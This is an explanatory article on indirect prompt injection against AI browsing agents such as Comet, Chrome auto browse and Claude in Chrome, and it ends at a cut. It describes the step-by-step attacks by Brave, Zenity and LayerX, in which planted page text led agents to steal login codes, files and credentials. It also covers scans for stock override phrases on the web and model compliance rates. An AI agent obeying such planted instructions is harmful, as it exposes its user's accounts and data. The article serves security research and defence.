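# Real-world attacks on AI browsing agents and how they are reported and tracked

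## What browsing agents are and what counts as an attack on one

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. It clicks, types, sends messages and buys things, often inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Some browsing agents are built into a browser (called an agentic browser or AI browser), and others are browser extensions. All of them read text written by strangers, so anyone who can put words on a page, including its owner, an advertiser or a customer reviewer, can try to manipulate the agent. Security researchers have made such attacks work on named browsers in tests. It is harder to say how often the attacks reach people outside tests, partly because "attack" can mean several different events, each visible to different people.

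### One task, step by step

In one ordinary use of a browsing agent, Jacob Bank, a vice-president of product at Google, had Chrome fill out a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). The feature he used, auto browse, is a fairly typical browsing agent, and Google has described how it works in some detail.

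According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user types a request into a browser panel, and Gemini, Google's AI model, drafts a plan. The user checks the plan and starts the task, which Chrome carries out in a separate tab. At each step, a planning model receives the content of the current page and picks the next action, such as a click, a typed entry or a move to another site (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The browser carries out the action, the new page content goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or a step needs the user.

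Google has added a second model to this loop, which compares each proposed action with the user's stated goal and can veto it. This model receives only a short description of the action, not the page's text, so that the text cannot influence it directly. Chrome also aims to ask the user before it sends a message or submits a form, and it may leave the last step of a payment to the user.

The harm an attack can do depends partly on which accounts the agent can access. Auto browse can open any site the user can, including sites where the user is already logged in, and with permission it can use Google's password manager to sign in to others. Google also runs a remote version in a separate browser away from the user's device, where the task stops if a site requires a login. A tricked agent can produce a bad summary or recommendation even without logins, but with the user's logins it can also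 read the user's mail.

### The forms in which a page reaches a model

A person looks at a page as the browser draws it. The model may receive something quite different. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, compared four common forms:

- Plain text, which a program produces by stripping out all markup and keeping the words.
- HTML, the page's source code, with its tags, attributes, scripts and comments.
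- The raw response, which adds the headers, lines of technical information that a server sends along with a page and that browsers do not display.
- A snapshot, a structured description of the page after the browser has drawn it, which preserves cues about what is visible and what a visitor can click.

Some agents also work from screenshots, which the study did not cover. A screenshot leaves out headers and comments but can still include tiny or pale text.

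The form matters because people who plant instructions usually hide them from human readers. In HTML, a model may notice that a sentence is inside a comment or styled to be invisible. Once a program has converted the page to plain text, the same sentence looks like any other. To measure the effect, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions they had found on real websites and gave each to 13 models in all four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. Each time, they asked the model to summarize the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of the plain-text runs, 1.1% of the HTML runs, 1.1% of the snapshot runs, and 0.2% of the raw-response runs.

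Part of that gap comes from failed runs rather than resistance to attacks. HTML and raw responses were too long for some models to take in, so 20.3% and 25.8% of those runs, respectively, ended in errors. Only 3.5% of snapshot runs ended in errors, and their rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate, so they are better evidence that structure helps. Small models on plain text did worst, at 8.0%.

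None of these figures is a success rate against a browsing agent. Khodayari and colleagues tested models that wrote summaries. The models had no mailbox to open and no second model checking their actions. The researchers warn against reading the results as rates for complete agents.

### The products in use in late 2026

Companies rename and replace these products so quickly that some of the published evidence is about software nobody can run any more. The main case is Atlas, the browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, and pointed users to its ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. The extension has since taken over much of what Atlas did. Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* that an October update lets ChatGPT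 compare information across a user's open tabs. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, a mode named Work also lets it control those tabs, fill out forms and send messages on sites where the user is already logged in, such as Gmail. The extension's store listing shows about 7 million users.

Google's auto browse reached Chrome on Android in May 2026. In December, Google opened it to subscribers of its cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India. Anthropic piloted its Claude in Chrome extension in 2025 and has now released it generally. The extension works through the user's existing logins, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and comes with all paid plans. Anthropic has also rebranded the extension's main panel as Claude Cowork, the name of its general work agent, according to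 *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

Jungco (2026) reported in *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* that Microsoft dropped the name "Copilot Mode" in May and made its functions part of the ordinary Edge browser. The part of Edge that clicks and types for the user is called Browse with Copilot. Perplexity's browser is still called Comet. According to Cubbins (2026) in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, Comet has required what Perplexity calls Computer credits to control the browser since September, which has annoyed paying subscribers. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* covers a privacy lawsuit that Comet users brought in late November.

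### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, to make it do something its user did not ask for. It is called "indirect" because the instructions arrive through that content, whereas in a direct attack the user types a manipulative request into the chatbot. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains the term through the history of the products. Early chatbots held a conversation between one person and one model. Later products brought in material from the internet, which made it possible for a third party to inject instructions into the conversation.

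The weakness comes from how a language model takes its input. A browsing agent's model receives the developer's standing rules, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and the page content as a single sequence. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, and training makes the model tend to respect those marks, but nothing in the software enforces them. Khodayari and colleagues similarly report that many applications mix instructions and outside data in one natural-language text and have no reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary.

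A developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction on a page, because many are legitimate. A form may tell the visitor to enter the date in a certain order, or a checkout page may tell the visitor to accept the terms before continuing, and an agent that ignored such instructions would fail at its task. The agent has to follow only the instructions that serve the user's request, which requires judging what they mean, and a model can get that wrong.

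Developers try to make models less likely to follow instructions planted in web pages. Google uses a technique called spotlighting, which tells the model to prefer user and system instructions over anything on the page, and trains Gemini on known attacks. OpenAI has worked on training models to separate trusted from untrusted instructions. Still, Parker, who writes for Chrome's security team, calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model followed the planted instruction even after pointing it out. This is why the checks in Chrome's loop, such as the second model and the requests for confirmation, sit outside the planning model.

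People plant instructions for different reasons. Google searched archived web pages up to February 2026 and found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests that AI systems stay away, notes from site owners who wanted summaries to include useful context, and a small number of attempts to steal data. All of these fit the description of text that tries to steer an AI system away from what its user asked, but asking for a fuller summary is hardly an attack. The serious cases also vary. OpenAI gives the examples of an apartment listing with hidden text that makes the agent recommend it over better ones, and an email that leads an agent to send the user's bank statements to a stranger.

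### Four findings and who can observe them

Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to summarise a shop's page about a kettle. One customer review contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest message from the user's bank and forward it to an outside address. At this point four things may be true, and each needs its own evidence.

The first finding is that someone planted an instruction. This is true as soon as the review goes online, even if no agent ever visits. Anyone who fetches the page can confirm it, and a crawler, a program that fetches pages in bulk, can check billions of pages. Google searched the public web partly because it is easy to observe. But Common Crawl, the public archive that Google used, skips sites that require a login or ask crawlers to stay out, so it lacks most social media. A site's operator can also serve one version of a page to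 AI agents and another to everyone else, which is called cloaking, and the archive will then hold only the harmless version. Reports that researchers have found injections "in the wild" usually rest on this first finding. The phrase means that the text turned up outside a researcher's test, not that any agent read it.

The second finding is exposure, which means that an agent in real use reads the planted instruction. The review might sit on the kettle page for a year without a visit from an agent. Or an agent might visit and never receive the text, because its software dropped that part of the page. In the full design for Chrome, for instance, the browser withholds embedded frames unrelated to the task, so an instruction inside an advertisement would not reach the model. The first version that Google built was simpler. The shop may notice the visit, but it cannot know what the model received.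 The developer can know much more. TechSpot reports that auto browse streams the agent's interactions with pages to Google's servers, where Gemini processes them, and a classifier checks every page the agent sees for signs of injection. Google concedes that this classifier cannot catch everything, so even the developer's count of exposures would be too low. Microsoft says that all actions of Browse with Copilot run locally in the user's browser, but this doesn't establish how much of the page Microsoft can see or keep.

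Compliance comes third, when the agent follows the planted instruction instead of the user's request or in addition to it. In the example, the agent opens the user's webmail and forwards the bank's message. The developer may have a record of that action, but someone has to compare it with the request and the page to recognise it as compliance, since many users do want their agents to forward email. The user may also notice it. Chrome shows a log of the agent's steps while it works, and afterwards the browsing history marks which sites the agent visited.

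When an action needs confirmation, the model can follow a planted instruction without the agent carrying it out. This happens if the model proposes to forward the message and the user refuses or the second model vetoes the step. Developers would publish different compliance rates for the same events depending on whether they count proposals or completed actions.

Harm, the last of the four, is a loss to someone that follows from compliance. The bank's message has leaked as soon as it leaves the mailbox. If the attacker then uses it to get at the user's money, that loss may come days later, and the user or the bank will be the one to notice. The bank sees a suspicious transfer, but nothing in its records connects the transfer to a kettle review. Some losses go unnoticed. For example, a user who rents the second-best apartment on an agent's advice has little reason to suspect the listing.

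Each finding depends on the one before it, and no single observer sees all four. A crawler operator can see the planted text, the developer may see whether an agent was exposed to it and complied, and the user or the bank sees the loss. Connecting these findings would take records from several parties, matched by time and account. How much a statement about the threat shows therefore depends on who made it and what they could have seen. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". The company runs automated monitors for injection in its products, so it had evidence that outsiders lack. But it did not specify whether it meant few planted instructions, few exposures or few cases of compliance, and it gave no count.

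Harm can also occur without an attack. Google warns that auto browse may mistakenly complete a purchase without permission or put the wrong quantity in a cart. A user who finds a strange order on a card statement would need the text of the pages the agent read to tell whether a mistake or an injection caused it. Fraud committed with an agent also differs from indirect prompt injection, because an agent used to cheat a shop or a bank is doing what its user asked. Indirect prompt injection makes the agent act against its user, for example by leaking a private email when the user asked for a summary of a kettle.

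## What researchers have done to AI browsers in tests

Outsiders can rarely watch a browsing agent comply with a planted instruction, so researchers stage the attack themselves. They write the instruction, put it on a page, send their own agent there and record what it does. This section looks closely at two such tests, one by Brave, which makes its own browser, and one by LayerX, a browser-security company.

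### Brave's test of Comet

Brave published its test of Perplexity's browser, Comet, in August 2025. The task was about as ordinary as a browsing agent gets. As Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe it, the user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarizing the page. One comment under the post contained an instruction behind a spoiler tag, a Reddit feature that blanks out text until the reader clicks on it. A human visitor would have seen only a blank bar, but Comet's model received the words, and the agent then did the following:

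1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It began a new login with that address, at a variant of Perplexity's web address where the user's existing login did not count. Perplexity therefore emailed the user a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

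With those two items, the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account. The user had done nothing after the first click.

The attack worked because Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Browsers have rules that stop one site's code from reading another site's data, but those rules did not help here because the agent, not code from Reddit, opened Gmail with the user's access.

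Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to be patched, and Brave published on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib later added a note to their post saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again. This account of Perplexity's response comes from Brave, but the sequence is believable because a retest shows only that the injection wordings the tester tried no longer work, and an attacker can always try others.

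Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep the user's request separate from page content, check each proposed action against that request, ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and keep agent mode separate from ordinary browsing. Chrome's later design includes the action checks and the confirmation requests. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

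Other AI browsers were vulnerable too. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a follow-up on Comet and other browsers, called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge", and Brave later added details of an injection in Opera Neon. Another security company, Zenity, attacked Comet with a calendar invitation. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026), when a user asked Comet to carry out a routine task such as accepting the invitation, the agent read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. It still gave the expected answer, so the user had no obvious reason to look further. A variant of the attack manipulated the agent's access to a password manager. Perplexity addressed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity went public in March 2026.

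In August 2026, Zenity presented attacks of the same family at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the products as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft Edge. Comet was included again, five months after the repair.

### LayerX's puzzle page

LayerX tested six products with the same web page, and all six followed its instructions. LayerX calls the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is conditioned to obey a phrase. The Hacker News (2026) reported on the technique in June.

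The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on the page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, so to continue, the agent had to answer that two plus two is five. The last step was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to a GitHub repository (a store of code and files) in an account the user was logged in to. The agent copied a set of login credentials from the text box, passed them to the attacker and finished the puzzle.

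The credentials were harmless ones that LayerX's researchers had put in a plaintext file for the agent to find, in what the company describes as a controlled test environment. Some coverage left this out. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reported that the browsers "handed over their users' passwords", although the test had no users in the ordinary sense and nobody lost a password. Of the four findings, LayerX supplied the planted instruction and the exposure, observed the compliance, and staged the harm.

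LayerX published this record of how the companies answered:

| Product | Company | Date of LayerX's report | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed / ignored |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
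| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX does not say why Perplexity closed the report, what Anthropic changed, or which versions it retested and when. The retest details no longer matter for Atlas, because OpenAI shut the browser down two months after the test became news.

A closed report is also weak evidence that a company found nothing wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic rejected a report from Forever Security, which had found that a local file could read the rest of the disk through Claude Desktop. But Anthropic accepted as valid a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day later, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

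LayerX explains its result by saying that an agent that accepts the logic of a game stops applying its safety rules to real actions. That may be right, but the test doesn't establish it, because LayerX describes no comparison run in which a plain page asked for the same file. Some of the six agents might have copied the file without the game, especially since the request mentioned only a text box and the redirect hid where the box was.

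Whatever its effect on the agent's model, the game makes things harder for one common defence, a separate model that checks the agent's actions, like Chrome's. In Brave's test, such a checker could easily have rejected opening Gmail, because summarizing a Reddit post didn't require it. In LayerX's test, the user asked the agent to win a game, and copying from a text box appeared to be the way to win. A checker given a short description of that action might well allow it. Chrome was not among the six products tested.

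LayerX's own, simpler proposal is that the agent ask the user before reading anything from a logged-in account. If the agent had asked to read from GitHub, the user could have noticed that the puzzle involved another site. Asking every time would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, which is presumably why developers don't make their agents do it.

### Injection and ordinary software flaws

Some attacks take over a browsing agent by exploiting mistakes in the software around the model, rather than through indirect prompt injection. ShadowPrompt, which the security company Koi described in March 2026, let any website send commands to Anthropic's Chrome extension as if the user had typed them. The extension accepted messages from every address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a component from an outside supplier, Arkose Labs, that checks whether a visitor is human, and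 an outdated version of it let attackers run their own code there. When a user visited an attacker's page, the page could load that component invisibly and use it to send the extension a command, without the user doing anything else.

Brave's attack worked because Comet's model treated a stranger's comment as an instruction. In ShadowPrompt, the software mislabelled the sender, so the model received what looked like a genuine request from its user, and training it to distrust web pages would not have helped. The repair was also different, because it checks the sender's address, and rewording the attacker's command cannot bypass that check. Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and on 15 January 2026 Anthropic limited the extension to messages from exactly one address. Three days later Koi confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Arkose Labs repaired its component in February, which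 protected people who still had the old extension.

BragJack, from September 2026, shows the same distinction across five products: Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Gal Weizman of Forever Security built a malicious browser extension that needed only the kind of permissions ad blockers routinely have. The extension inserted code into web pages that the AI assistants trusted, such as the Gemini app inside Chrome, and sent commands from those pages. Weizman calls this "prompt forcing" because the attacker gives the agent a complete request instead of hiding instructions in content it reads. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* points out that the victim must already have installed the extension, so visiting a page is not enough for the attack to work.

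The companies handled BragJack much as they handle other software flaws. Two of the five flaws received numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, one in Chrome (severity 8.8 out of 10) and one in Edge (4.2). Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in early July. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* reports that the five companies paid Weizman a total of $20,500, ranging from $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet to $600 from Anthropic. According to Ankura (2026), the vendors have patched the flaws and there are no known attacks in the wild.

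The two kinds of attack can look the same to the victim. In Weizman's test of Comet, the hijacked agent opened the mailbox, summarized the five latest emails and sent the summary to another address. In Brave's test, a Reddit comment also made Comet read mail and send out part of it.

The two kinds can also combine, as in Brave's injection, which depended partly on a quirk of web addresses that got around the user's existing login. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces attacks on several agentic browsers to weak separation between sites, a problem that web developers spent years solving for ordinary browsers. Better separation can limit what an agent can reach after it follows a planted instruction, but it won't stop the model from following one. Borah (2026) points out in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that companies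 patch mistakes in the code, but no patch removes the authority that the agent needs for its work.

### What a successful test assumes

A successful demonstration shows that an attack can work on one version of one product, which is enough to refute a claim that the product is immune. It does not measure how likely a user is to suffer the attack, because the researchers controlled several conditions that vary in ordinary use.

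Researchers choose which page the AI browser visits in a test. Brave's testers opened the Reddit thread themselves, so Comet was certain to be exposed to the malicious comment. An ordinary Comet user would have to come across that thread before a moderator removed the comment.

How realistic a test is also depends on the task the user gives the agent. People routinely use these products to summarize long threads, so Brave's choice of that task does little to weaken its result. People less often ask an agent to solve a stranger's puzzle, although an attacker could try to make this more common by offering a prize. Zenity's calendar invitation requires less of the victim than either task, since the attacker can send it directly to a chosen person.

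The user must also be logged in to the right accounts. Brave's attack needed Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit, and would have failed at the third step if the user's one-time codes went to a different mail service. LayerX's attack needed a GitHub login that gave access to something worth copying. Many people stay logged in to their mail all day, so this assumption is realistic for Gmail and less so for a company's code. Google's remote version of auto browse works without those logins, so it could not have completed either attack.

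Finally, researchers can repeat an attack as often as they like, and a recording shows only the attempt that worked. A model's output can vary from run to run, so the same text can succeed once and fail the next time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

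Neither Brave nor LayerX states how many attempts it made. Their attacks may have worked every time, but a single success is consistent with a wide range of success rates. Forever Security disclosed more about a later test of Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in browser. In that test, a web page got the agent to propose a hidden command, which the user approved with one keypress. Help Net Security notes that this attack depends on the model and "doesn't work every time".

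Real attackers can also retry, though. They can install the same browser and refine an instruction's wording before publishing it, and OpenAI uses an automated attacker to test its own agent in this way. Even a low success rate may produce victims if enough agents read the planted instruction. But an individual user would want to know how often an attack succeeds against one agent on one visit, and neither demonstration measures that.

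The testers also have commercial interests. Brave was building a competing agent, Leo, when it tested Comet, and said it did so to compare implementations. It reported no equivalent test of Leo in its post. Koi ends its account of ShadowPrompt by offering to demonstrate its product for monitoring browser extensions. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, follows its report on the Gemini flaw in Chrome with a recommendation for the company's Prisma Browser. These interests affect which products get tested and how alarming the headlines are, and a company has little reason to publish failed attacks.

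They are a poor reason to dismiss the results, since Anthropic confirmed ShadowPrompt within a day and five companies paid for BragJack. The evidence for BioShocking is weaker because LayerX itself reported the statuses in its table, including OpenAI's fix.

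## Two scans of the public web for planted instructions

Brave and LayerX wrote their own planted instructions. Researchers have to search the web to learn whether other people plant them too. Two teams searched Common Crawl and published their results in April 2026. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of one snapshot and counted nearly everything they found. Google's threat intelligence team searched several snapshots and described the kinds of instructions it found, but the only figure it gave for them was a 32% rise in malicious cases. A search like this can establish only the first of the four findings, that someone planted an instruction.

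### Searching for phrases and discarding false positives

Having a language model read more than a billion pages would cost too much, so both teams began by searching for phrases. Khodayari and colleagues collected phrases from earlier research and from published attacks. Typical ones tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, take on a new role or reveal what it has been told. The researchers then swapped in other verbs and nouns to get 3,963 phrases, and used an algorithm that searches each page for all of them in a single pass.

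They ran this search on 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 snapshot, across 24.8 million hosts (a host is the part of a web address that names the server, such as news.example.com). Common Crawl finds pages mainly through links, sitemaps and feeds, so it can miss servers that nothing links to. To find some of these, the researchers also searched for their phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find machines by scanning internet addresses.

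A phrase search also finds many pages that discuss prompt injection, such as tutorials that quote attacks. Khodayari and colleagues therefore grouped the matches by wording, context and position on the page, and two reviewers judged whether each group addressed an AI system or only discussed prompt injection. They checked the hardest cases one by one.

| Source | Phrase matches | Confirmed instances | Pages | Hosts |
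|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All three | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

In Common Crawl, 43% of the matches were planted instructions. The share was lower by host. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 285 (29%) contained an instruction meant for an AI system.

Nearly every match from Censys and Shodan passed, partly because the researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header without reviewing it. They reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there, which is sensible, since tutorials don't appear in headers. But 7,887 of the 15,387 instances the paper calls validated are in headers, so reviewers never judged about half of them.

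Google had the same problem with false positives. In its early experiments, most matches came from research papers, educational posts and security articles. It then had Gemini judge what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Google does not say how many matches it started with, how many it kept, or how often reviewers overruled Gemini.

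The last of these could matter a great deal, judging by a later study of GitHub. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) first searched one month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases. After filtering, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false positives. They then searched instead for text that GitHub does not display to human readers, and had two language models sort it. Of the items that reached human review, the models had labeled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of those. They also found 11 attacks that the models had put in a milder category. If Gemini did no better on web pages, the quality of Google's results depends almost entirely on its human reviewers.

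### How common the instructions are

The Common Crawl figures give a rate of about 8 pages per million (9,676 out of 1.2 billion). The rate by host is 285 out of 24.8 million, or roughly one in 87,000.

Nakibly and Babo cite a higher rate from the same study, 13 per million pages. They got it by dividing all 15,387 instances by the 1.2 billion URLs. That counts a page with three instructions three times, and it includes the instances from Censys and Shodan, which did not come from those URLs. Censys and Shodan returned only pages that already matched a phrase, so their results can't be turned into a rate.

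The true rate is probably higher than 8 per million, because the search could only find text that used one of its phrases. Khodayari and colleagues note that it may miss instructions in other languages, in images, in unusual wording, or on pages that use cloaking. They report that 99% of the instances tell the model to drop its current task, but this is partly because many of the search phrases say that. The search would probably have missed an apartment listing that quietly asked an agent to rank it first without telling it to ignore anything.

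The total of 2,042 hosts is harder to interpret because 1,018 of them carry the same template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. The paper also reports that a header called X-LLM carried planted instructions on 1,017 hosts. It does not connect the two numbers, but they are so close that the same thousand or so hosts are probably sending the template in that header. At least 733 of the hosts with this template must have come from Censys or Shodan, since Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts in all.

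It seems more likely that one company runs all these servers with a shared configuration, or that some server software sends the header by default, than that a thousand site owners copied a line from the same blog post. If so, half of the host count reflects a single decision. To find out, outsiders would need to apply for the full data, because the researchers published the planted text but withheld the addresses to protect site owners. For now, the 285 hosts from Common Crawl are a better guide to how many sites do this.

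Nakibly and Babo ran into a similar problem and could measure it. Many GitHub projects have a form for new posts, and GitHub copies the form's text, including its hidden notes, into every post. The researchers compared their findings with the projects' forms and saw that 60% was copied text that the person posting had not written.

Repetition also inflates the count within single sites. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 instances into 363 templates and found that 54 of them cover 95% of all instances. They take this as a sign that prompt injection is becoming routine, though they report no evidence of coordination. But four of the ten templates found on the most pages appear on only one host each, and together they account for 2,811 instances. A fifth, which asks the model to tell a story, adds 1,463 instances from two hosts. An operator who puts one sentence in a page layout repeats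 it on every page that uses the layout, so a high instance count doesn't show that many people have adopted a technique. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, is better evidence of adoption because it appears on 373 hosts.

### Who plants instructions and what they want

In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the instances were first-party content, placed by the site's own operator. Another 17.6% were in material that sites publish for others, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and came from only 25 hosts. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 instances, were in comments and other user posts. Attacks like the one Brave staged, in which a stranger leaves a comment on someone else's page, belong to this smallest group. However, Common Crawl omits most social media, where users write nearly everything.

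To work out what the instructions were meant to achieve, Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar texts and assigned each group one or more aims. Because an instance can have several aims, the counts for each aim add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
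| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the wording of an instruction often doesn't show which its author intended. Most of the disruptive instructions are requests for garbage, such as random numbers or the same word repeated millions of times. A site owner might plant one to stop AI companies from using the site's text. One example that the researchers list under protection also includes a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

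Khodayari and colleagues conclude that most of the instructions are aimed at crawlers and other programs that collect text in bulk, not at browsing agents. A browsing agent that visits the same page for a user may still read the instruction and return nonsense, even if the site owner didn't mean to interfere with that user.

Sites that try to detect AI visitors typically instruct the model to include an odd phrase in its answer, which lets an employer, for example, recognize a job application written by AI. Fewer pages are honeypots, or traps, that instruct the agent to do something revealing, such as contact a certain web address.

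The promotional instructions are closer to what a browsing agent's user would worry about, because an agent that obeyed one while comparing products could give its user bad advice. They include 1,040 attempts to promote content or products, 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to favor a job candidate. Another 542 are instructions to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject, though nearly all of those come from one site.

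Attempts to obtain data are very rare, with 13 instances. Nine are requests for the model's system prompt (the developer's standing rules), and revealing it would not directly harm a user. Only four are requests for secrets such as access keys. Another 157 instances, counted under disruption, contain commands for actions such as deleting files or erasing a database.

Google seems to have found much the same range of aims, although it gives no counts for its categories. One site sent AI visitors to a second page that streams text without end, presumably to waste their resources. Some promotional text seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Besides the few attempts to steal data, Google's malicious group included several sites with commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thinks these commands are unlikely to work, and it attributes most of what it saw to individual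 site authors running experiments or playing pranks.

The two teams' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation. Both searched the same archive for similar phrases, so if one team missed an attack because of its wording or location, the other probably would have too.

### How much of this a browsing agent would read

About half of the instances in the dataset are in headers, so an agent that works from a page's text, a screenshot or a snapshot would not normally receive them. Without these, the Common Crawl total falls from 12,075 instances to 6,667, or between five and six per million URLs.

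Some of the others are also in places that many agents don't read. Across all three sources, 2,892 instances are in comments in the page's code, in metadata, or in structured data written for search engines. The remaining 4,608 instances, about 30% of the total, are in ordinary page elements such as paragraphs and boxes.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 87% of all instances are invisible to human visitors. This is weak evidence of stealth, since most of these instances are invisible only because of where they are, such as in a header, which is a normal place for an operator to leave a message for machines. Concealment is easier to infer when the text is in an ordinary page element. The researchers checked such cases in January 2026 by opening the pages in an automated browser and examining the size, color and position of the text. They classed 2,703 instances as not visible and 236 as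 visible. Most of the remaining instances had disappeared from their pages.

The most common ways of hiding text were giving it a color close to the background, covering it with another element, and placing it outside the visible part of the page. Some of this text may be readable. For example, the color test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, but many people can read gray text slightly below that ratio. Still, many instances combined several methods, such as tiny text in a matching color underneath another element, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that.

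How often agents come across these pages also depends on which sites they visit. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates on sites outside the top 100,000. Browsing agents presumably spend most of their time on popular sites, as their users do, so the share of their visits that reach such a page could be well below 8 per million. But job, shopping and web-hosting sites had raised rates even near the top of the ranking, and people might well ask an agent to shop or apply for jobs. Neither team could measure how often agents reach these pages, because they had no data on agents' visits.

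### What models did with the instructions

In the summary test by Khodayari and colleagues, the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs across all four page formats, or about 1.6%. Without the 654 runs that ended in errors, the rate is 1.8%.

The results varied a lot between models. Three small models accounted for 50 of the 81 cases. The two closed-source models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed an instruction in 5 of their 800 runs. They also pointed out the planted text in a quarter of their runs, compared with about 5% for the small models. Commercial browsing agents probably run on models more like GPT-5.4, so the overall rate slightly overstates the risk to them. The risk is higher for cheap agents built on small models.

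The 1.6% is harder to interpret for two reasons. The researchers chose 100 distinct instructions, so one that appeared on thousands of pages counted the same as one that appeared once. The result therefore describes the variety of planted text rather than the average page. They also do not say whether they excluded instructions that appear only in headers. If the sample included any, the model never received them in the plain-text, HTML and snapshot runs, and the rates for those formats are too low.

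More importantly, the models were only writing summaries, so following a planted instruction could mean something as harmless as switching to German. Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) that when the security company Zscaler tested an agent that could take actions on a live scam page, four of the 26 models it tried made the payment.

Nakibly and Babo came closer to testing actions. They gave 43 real attacks they had found on GitHub to five models acting as coding agents. The models had fake tools, such as a command line, that only recorded what each model tried to do. The researchers then repeated each run without the hidden text, and counted an action as compliance only if the model didn't take it the second time.

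Four models never complied. The fifth, a small and fast OpenAI model, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks, in full or in part. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four, gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs with the hidden text, so it didn't do the legitimate work either. These were coding tasks, and each model gave only one response, so the rates don't apply to browsers. But as in the summary test, small models did worst.

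### Whether planted instructions are becoming more common

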